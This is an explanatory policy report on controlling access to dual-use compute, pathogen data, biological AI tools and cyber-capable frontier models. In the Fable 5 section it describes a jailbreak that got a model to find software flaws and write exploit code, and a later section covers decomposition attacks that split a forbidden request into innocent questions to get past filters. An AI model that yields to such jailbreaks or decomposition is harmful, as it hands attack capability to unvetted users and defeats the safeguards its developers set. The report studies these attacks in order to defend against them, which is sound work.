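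An operator can also often tell different jobs apart by monitoring power, network traffic and the type of arithmetic. Chips training one large model together run at a steady high load, exchange results after every step and periodically save a copy of the weights. When a finished model answers users' queries, the load rises and falls with demand. Physics simulations can also keep many chips working in step, but they often use more precise arithmetic than AI training. A user can disguise a training run, but doing so slows the run down.

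An operator cannot tell what a model is learning from the chips used, the running time and the network traffic. These may be the same for a team that trains on repaired code and a team that trains on working attacks. To distinguish them, the operator would have to read the code and data or test the finished model. Users with medical or commercial data would object to that, and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of governing AI through compute. They suggest monitoring methods that preserve privacy but say these still need research.

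Operators can more easily check whether a job matches its proposal. If a team that asked for 200 separate runs starts a single run on its entire allocation, the operator can stop it and ask why. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had misused supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000, using more than $150,000 of computing time. But an honest flaw-finder team would pass the check, because it would be doing what the reviewers had approved.

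### The authorization gap

Researchers who are awarded access to computing or a model must still follow their university's rules on software, data, contracts and student participation, which the provider cannot waive. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between being awarded AI access and having permission to use it for the intended research.

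Lavinda, a chemist, collected the public terms of 15 academic access programmes on 19 September 2026 and analysed the ten that met her criteria. She answered the same set of questions about each programme in two separate AI-assisted passes. AI companies ran six of the ten, universities or a consortium ran three, and the tenth was NAIRR. Most offered models or credits rather than time on a supercomputer.

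She had expected to find many hidden requirements, meaning steps that only the researcher's institution could complete, but each pass found just three. Of the ten programmes, nine explained who could apply, but six gave no duration for the access and seven reported no measure of its use or results. One pass found five programmes that did not assign responsibility for how people used the access, and the other found seven.

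Lavinda also found that eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the pass, did not establish a clear route from the award to the intended use that required no further action by the institution. This is her weakest figure, because it includes programmes where a barrier was only possible or the terms were unclear, and only five of the ten received the same classification in both passes.

The second part of the study followed her own award, a workspace with 25 seats for her team. Her university's policy required a review of even free AI tools. She asked the IT department whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but she had no answer 18 days later, or by the time she published the paper. This is a single case, reported by the person waiting, so it cannot show how common such delays are, and 18 days is not long compared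 with NAIRR's own review. But it shows how a provider can count access as delivered before the university has cleared the planned research to start.

Unclear responsibility can also let a dual-use project through too easily. A shared AI laboratory and a researcher's university might each assume that the other had checked the project for misuse. Lavinda recommends that programmes name who is responsible for added participants and data restrictions, and record whether the institution has cleared the work. A shared laboratory could go further and keep an account closed until both it and the university had approved the project's purpose. But researchers whose universities had nobody assigned to give that approval could not use their awards.

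## Graded access to biological data and AI tools

Unlike the scientific reviewers at public computing centres, the committees that control human genome data judge whether a planned use is acceptable and can refuse it. In late 2025 and early 2026, biosecurity specialists published two plans to extend this kind of check, one to data about dangerous viruses and the other to AI tools for biology.

### Human genome data

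A person's genome can identify them and reveal inherited disease in their relatives, so research collections rarely publish individual records. Researchers who want these records apply to a data access committee, which checks who the applicant is and whether the project fits what the volunteers agreed to. NIH staffs its committees with its own employees. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, has a committee to ensure that users are "bona fide researchers", as Carter and Butchello note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

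If the committee approves, the researcher and usually their institution sign an agreement that limits them to the approved project and forbids them to share the data or try to identify anyone. Some collections add a secure research environment. In England's OpenSAFELY, for example, researchers submit code that runs on patients' health records, but they never see the records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

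According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2025), NIH committees can take months to consider an access request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of study, and appealing is difficult or impossible.

The controls have also failed in several ways. In 2008 geneticists showed that anyone with a sample of a person's DNA could tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. NIH moved such averages behind its access controls, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. In 2009 a team at Yale University withdrew a published paper because the paper had broken an embargo on genetic data from NIH. In 2023 attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, a consumer genetic testing company. They collected data on 6.9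 million customers because the service let relatives see parts of each other's profiles.

These failures harmed the privacy of the people in the data. A leak of data on how to make a virus more contagious could harm people outside the study, so a system that is good enough for human genomes may be too weak for pathogen data.

### Five levels for virus data

In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) told a congressional committee that scientists already accept limits on data to protect privacy, and that a narrow set of pathogen data needs similar protection. Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. A short version appeared in *Science* in February 2026. The BDLs are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond.

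The table follows the fuller version by Bloomfield and colleagues. Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with managed accounts | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
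| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks in the data |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that could infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure research environment with closer tracking and facial recognition |

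Data about a single virus could fall into several levels. The genome of a bird flu virus would be at level 1 on its own, and measurements of how well the virus binds to the tissues of different animals would probably be at level 2. Data on how easily it spreads between ferrets would be at level 3. A set of mutations shown to make it spread better than the natural strain would be at level 4. The results of the 2011 ferret experiments would probably also be at level 4 if they were new today.

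Controls on access to biological data are not new. The proposal covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that this is because nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The proposal can therefore slow the growth of dangerous public data but cannot reduce the amount already available.

Pannu expects the restrictions to affect very little data. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, she called 99% "a pretty good guess" for the share that would stay fully open, and thought levels 3 and 4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. She added that nobody tracks these datasets well enough to give reliable numbers, and that work in private companies is especially hard to see.

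Even if the guess is right, the rules would affect virologists far more than other biologists. Level 1 includes the genome sequence of nearly any virus except those that infect microbes such as bacteria. A plant virologist who now downloads sequences anonymously would need an account to download new ones.

Several of the technical controls are not ready. The hidden marks at level 2 rely on DNA having more than one way to spell most of a protein's building blocks, so a provider can give each user a copy that is spelled slightly differently but encodes the same proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that these marks may not survive editing or laboratory work. They also think it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden over the long term from the people who run the computers.

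A larger difficulty is that researchers would have to train AI models inside the secure environment. Existing environments handle statistical studies of health records well, but they are unproven for large training runs. Under the proposal, researchers could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. A shared AI laboratory could help, since it would have the necessary compute and could keep the finished model on its own machines.

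### Who decides the level

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, to write the rules. A lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to an independent body, an option genome researchers usually don't have.

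The rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants, closing the gap that let Boston University make its hybrid covid virus without telling NIH. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept an interim version from NIH. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses using NIH's grant conditions for this, and claims that most of the high-level data comes from the United States. If so, an AI laboratory elsewhere might need American permission to train on it.

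Disputes over which level data belongs in seem likely. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that government auditors also found too vague. Yet they define each of their own restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They expect the Board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Lists would make data easier to classify, but would omit any risks the Board had not foreseen.

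No such board existed when they wrote, and progress in Congress has been slow. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a US commission on biotechnology recommended that the Department of Energy build a "Web of Biological Data" as a single point of entry for researchers. In December 2025, Pannu urged Congress to pass a bill that would create this system with tiers of access. In May 2026, Judd still described federal biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*.

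### Does withholding data limit a model?

The plan assumes that a model cannot easily acquire a dangerous ability without data on the subject. Pannu prefers to control data because academic biologists routinely share and modify each other's models, and she thinks controls on the models would be very hard to introduce. Data on what a virus's genes do is more practical to control, since producing it takes a laboratory, money and skill.

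The best evidence comes from two models whose developers deliberately left out virus data. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, removed viral proteins from the training data of an open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That version did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

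Some of the researchers who proposed the BDLs later reversed the exclusion in Evo 2 by training it further on sequences from human viruses. The model became better at predicting human-virus sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the covid virus would escape immunity. The experiment supports the claim that data matters, but it also shows that one developer achieves little by excluding data if the model's weights and the missing data are both public.

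The evidence against the assumption concerns which data a model needs. The plan puts functional data, which links a virus's genes to its behaviour, at the strictest levels on the grounds that sequences alone reveal too little. But the plan acknowledges that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. Researchers have also used genome models to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and made working ones in a laboratory. If future models can learn enough from sequences, the plan's tightest controls will be on the wrong data, and the sequences that matter will be at level 1.

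All of this evidence is preliminary, because it rests mainly on two models and on benchmark scores, and some of it comes from people who favour the controls. It is still more encouraging than for software, where leaving out attack code would probably achieve less. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) similarly concludes that AI tools for biology will probably continue to depend on large biological datasets.

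Developers currently decide for themselves which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some companies guess and leave out virus data. If governments controlled the most dangerous data at its source, developers could release some models openly with less worry about what data others might add to them.

### Data controls in an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An academic at the University of Virginia asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) whether this would have worked in January 2020. Researchers published the first genome of the covid virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories in many countries were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results.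 Much of this work might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the World Health Organization did not call it a pandemic until March.

An exception for the outbreak virus may also be too narrow. Pannu explained in her interview that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of earlier research on the related SARS virus. SARS was not causing an outbreak in 2020, so the exception as written would not have covered new data about it. Researchers with approval could still have used the data, but a laboratory new to coronaviruses would have had to apply during the emergency. The Board could reduce this problem by extending the exception to close relatives of the outbreak virus and setting in advance the conditions that trigger it.

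### Grading the tools

Carter and Butchello grade AI tools rather than data. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, then wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A tool's developer assigns it one of four risk levels, and the checks on users depend on that level and the kind of access.

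A user can either download the full model, with its code, training data and weights, or use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model hosted on the developer's machines. A hosted model needs lighter checks because the developer can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
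|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens, and validated with new experiments on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

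Level 2 looks too low for general models. Carter and Butchello themselves say that a tool may be riskier if it can work across many organisms. Someone who passes a basic check could download a general genome model and give it the extra training that restored Evo 2's ability with human viruses. A licence at this level would forbid sharing the model with unidentified people, but the developer would have trouble detecting violations.

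### One tool and one applicant

The tool at level 3, for example, designs versions of adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Many people have antibodies that can stop the treatment from working, so they would benefit from a version their immune systems do not recognise. A model that could design flu viruses to escape recognition in the same way would be dangerous.

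The developer would compare the tool with a list of possible misuses of virus-design software, then consider three factors that raise the risk: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. This tool produces new designs but probably would not work on other viruses, so it gets a medium rating.

Suppose a biologist at a two-year-old gene-therapy company in Kampala wants to use a biological AI tool through its API. The developer automatically checks her email address or phone number, then confirms that she belongs to an organisation with a legitimate interest in such tools. A company email address, a website or a reasonable explanation of her work would help. Once she has access, the developer can count her requests and look into any that are unrelated to gene therapy.

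Six months later, she wants to train the model further on her own results. Some APIs allow this without releasing the weights, which would be safer. If she needs the weights themselves, the developer verifies her identity by video call or from a government document. The developer also looks for publications, conference talks or other evidence that she is part of the scientific community, and may ask her to complete training on preventing misuse. She would also have to agree not to share the model.

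If the tool were at level 4, she would have to document a specific project. The developer might ask for proof of a grant, evidence that her institution supports or oversees the work, and the name of a colleague who knows the plans. A start-up funded by its founders might have none of these.

The people Carter and Butchello interviewed recognised that common tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over new organisations and researchers in poorer countries. One wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to evaluate the information users provide. That would be fairer to the biologist in Kampala, but flexible rules also help impostors, who can set up a website and a company email address in an afternoon. Reviewers could ask for a reference from a scientist they already trust, though this again favours people with connections.

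A second check may come later, because a computer design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. They ask risky customers for more evidence than the framework requires even at level 4, sometimes including a biosafety officer's signature. Pannu reported that more than 30 leading providers had promised to screen orders, but screening was voluntary as of December 2025, and she asked Congress to require it.

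### The cost of checking

The checks cost money to run. In six case studies by Carter and Butchello, smaller organisations mentioned the cost of hosting models and drafting legal agreements. Academic groups may also struggle to maintain checks as staff leave. US national laboratories already have the computers, lawyers and vetting staff, but foreign scientists may be reluctant to depend on a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

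Academic careers also reward open release. The Virginia academic, who serves on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to persuade committees to value open-source software, and that most would not yet give similar credit for a controlled-access model. Many journals and funders require authors to publish their data and tools. One national laboratory in the case studies restricted a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and found that few journals would accept papers about it.

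A shared AI laboratory could take over much of this work by hosting models and checking users for many academic groups. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for such platforms, and that these give reviewers full access to a model when they need it to verify a paper.

### Adoption so far

Several developers already grade access to biological tools, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on a website, but offers the weights only to non-commercial researchers. In October 2025, Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, announced a scheme aimed more directly at security. It requires tiered checks for access to the riskiest data and code from their study of how AI-designed sequences could evade the screening of DNA orders.

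The most ambitious adopter is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development worldwide. It is designing an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up vaccine work, from tracking a new pathogen to applying for regulatory approval. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen explain that users will face stricter checks for data and tools with greater potential for misuse. The same checks will protect patient records, human genomes and companies' secrets, so CEPI will not need a separate system for biosecurity.

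CEPI's choice is not an independent endorsement of NTI's framework. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote the framework, advises CEPI on biosecurity, and the charity Sentinel Bio supports both projects. CEPI has also asked RAND to identify ways people might misuse the platform.

In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held a workshop in Nairobi that again discussed who counts as a trusted user. Participants wanted the criteria to take account of local circumstances, and wanted representative bodies to oversee them. CEPI has promised clear, objective criteria set in advance. It may find that promise hard to reconcile with allowing for local circumstances, which leaves room for discretion.

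The platform will also test whether an operator can grade tools one at a time. CEPI plans to include AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, so a user might combine low-risk tools into a riskier process. CEPI wants another AI agent to watch for such combinations, but technical development of the platform had just begun when Carter and Olsen described it.

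## Vetted access to the strongest AI models in 2026

Plans for grading biological tools rely on developers being able to give each tool one risk level. That is harder with a general-purpose model, which might help one customer write invoices and another break into a bank's computers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had models that could find and exploit software flaws about as well as leading human experts, and had to decide who could use them. Anthropic chose the organisations itself, while OpenAI invited defenders to apply. By the end of the year the two companies' access rules had become much more alike.

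### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

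Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme had only one grade of access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, so cost was not much of a barrier.

Anthropic also controlled when the findings came out. It described some flaws in detail once maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the finding in April. A shared AI laboratory could use hashes the same way to let its scientists prove they were first with a result they cannot yet publish.

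Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new partners work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

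Governments and international bodies also wanted access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Such lobbying is to be expected when a company picks its own partners and has no application form, and it favours organisations that already know whom to contact.

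Choosing partners by hand was also too slow for the size of the problem. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools, so in June Glasswing was reaching at most about one in a thousand of them. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it had suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be better suited to run such work.

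### OpenAI invites applications

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By May it had three levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* compares how each responded to a request for a working attack on a known flaw. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused. The middle level, for vetted defenders, wrote the code and documented it. The top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also ran the attack against a test server and took control of it. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was no more capable than the standard model but refused fewer requests.

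The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, too few attempts to say which was better. The companies had therefore restricted models of roughly similar ability in very different ways. Anthropic denied access to nearly everyone, while OpenAI released its model to the public with filters meant to block abilities that vetted customers could unlock.

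When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, its goal was to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's 200 organisations because they don't show how many people OpenAI had admitted.

The programme later became Daybreak, with two tiers above ordinary use. OpenAI's overview says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red also permits authorised attacks, including penetration testing, in which a team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

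OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated critical for cybersecurity, in September. In November, ordinary customers and Blue users got Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red users got it with fewer refusals. Red organisations could also use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber but needed another approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

### The programmes by late 2026

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's design in stages. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 through products made by security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it opened Mythos models to applicants through a new version of its Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered a single level of access to less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three new tiers, and the table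 compares them with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business verification; secure login; access keys that expire within a week |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing; writing working attacks | Evidence of security expertise; background checks; company-controlled devices |
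| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Proof of authority to test such systems; in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on Astra | Identity verification; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

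Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but adjusts the safeguards. OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards. A Blue user must choose between Astra with its full safeguards and a weaker model that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users the less restricted version of Astra.

A volunteer who maintains a widely used program and wants help checking reports of flaws can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live selfie, and aims to reply within two days. For Daybreak Blue, she would also have to buy a hardware key to secure her account. Neither application requires an employer, a grant or a publication, so an independent maintainer has a better chance of getting access than under many of the checks proposed for biological tools.

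A new security firm would have more trouble getting access. For Red Team Access, a small firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It must also have at least two testers with professional certificates and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. These requirements make it hard for an impostor to qualify quickly, but they also exclude honest experts who started such a firm less than a year ago. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

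Both companies also limit what approved users can do. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. It requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data for monitoring, though some are exempt. If an organisation in the upper two tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users' requests get standard safeguards unless someone has turned it on.

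Anthropic also has rules for people who need a model's results but not the model itself. An approved security firm can apply to use Claude for a client, provided the firm's own staff review the work and the client never sees the model's raw output. A hospital could get a report on its software this way without passing any of the checks itself. OpenAI does not allow customer work under ordinary Daybreak access and refers firms to a separate partner programme.

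Existing Glasswing members will move to Specialized Access. Other applicants for that tier must show that they need to test critical systems by attacking them and that the tier below is not enough. Early members therefore still have some advantage, even though Anthropic now takes applications.

In November Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a newer model for vetted users at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. The April prices, which applied once a partner's free credits ran out, were $25 and $125. Lower prices help small defenders but also make vetting more important, because cost now limits dishonest users less.

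### Getting in through a contractor

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using it. The Next Web dates the report to 21 April and describes the group as members of a private online channel who collect information about unreleased AI models. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which summarised the Bloomberg report. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was hosted, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. They had reportedly used the model regularly since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

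PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes the company as saying on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The company said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. The details of how the group got in come from Bloomberg's contacts, and Anthropic's statement did not confirm them.

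If the report is right, the group never applied for access but got in through a company that already had it for another reason, so better checks on Glasswing's partners would not have helped. A shared AI laboratory would have many such organizations, including cloud providers, maintenance firms and the home universities of visiting scientists, and it would have to vet their staff as strictly as it vets the users of its models.

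By these accounts, the group could only query the model, so Anthropic could cut off its access. The damage would have been worse if the group had copied the weights.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its next model, then withdrew both three days later. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was available to the general public.

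Anthropic suspended access because of an order it received from the US government on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The firm calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

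Export controls can apply inside the United States because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order did not cover American citizens, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

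Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for releasing its models' weights. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier for others to check.

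The government's public reasons were more general. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration feared military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. The government's relations with Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

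Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners, so a vetted defender in Germany might still have been waiting for it after the German public had regained Fable 5.

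In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on rules for future models. Sobhan adds that the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic objected to the lack of a transparent legal process, not to the government having the power to stop an unsafe release. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others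 could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

The government had a reasonable case for acting before it knew all this. When someone first reports a jailbreak, nobody can be sure what else it makes possible, and a brief suspension allows time to test it. Limiting the suspension to foreigners is harder to justify, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

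### Government power over a shared laboratory

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed a much less restrictive executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It ruled out a compulsory licence for AI models, as Greenberg Traurig explains in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026).

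Officials had until 1 August to design this voluntary scheme, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins. Agencies also had to set up secret tests of how well models could hack. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, explains that the director of the NSA would decide which results made a model a "covered frontier model". A developer might therefore learn that its model was over the threshold but not exactly where the threshold was.

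The Fable 5 case showed that the government could already demand a licence under export law, without a licensing scheme for AI. When the Commerce Department withdrew its order, it said a licence was "no longer required" even for a deemed export, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

A similar order would be far more disruptive at an international laboratory than at Anthropic. If the laboratory were in the United States, the order could bar most of its staff from their own model. The laboratory could avoid a complete shutdown by recording each user's nationality during vetting. But then only Americans could use the model, perhaps for weeks, while the other member states kept paying. When CERN broke with Russia, its Council made the decision, and scientists were excluded based on their employer. Here a single member state would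 decide, and scientists could not regain access by changing jobs.

Putting the laboratory in another country would reduce the risk but not remove it. The withdrawn controls also covered "reexport", the sending of American technology from one foreign country to another. A centre in Geneva that tested an American company's model could lose access to it overnight. A laboratory that trained its own model would be less exposed, but would probably still need American-designed chips. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

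Government pressure can also work without an order. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not optimal. A treaty that protected a shared laboratory from formal orders would not stop a company from quietly agreeing to such a request.

The US government already takes part in individual decisions about access to Anthropic's top tier. If a European electricity company wanted Specialized Access to test its own grid, American officials would help review the application and could learn which systems the company thought were weak. A government might accept that from an ally, but a laboratory's members that are rivals of the United States would find it harder to accept.

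### Matching answers to credentials

The companies' programmes resemble a more detailed scheme that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed the year before. The dilemma is that a safety filter is applied only to the text of a request, and a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can send the same text. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A filter can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user can easily invent one.

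A model provider would work with experts to divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then decide which credential each one requires. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for editing genes require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

The system classifies the model's answer as the model produces it. If the answer falls into a restricted category, the system releases it only to users with the matching credential and shows other users which check to complete. In uncertain cases, it might release the answer but record the exchange for review.

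The scheme is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions. A filter that judges each question by its wording may allow all of them. Under access controls, an attacker would need a credential to get answers to the sensitive questions, however they were worded.

A laboratory with a model that finds software flaws might let anyone ask how a type of flaw arises. It could require an identity check before the model identified a flaw in a particular program, and a testing accreditation before it wrote a working attack. A program's maintainer could then use the model to find flaws, while an accredited professional tester could also use the same model to write attacks.

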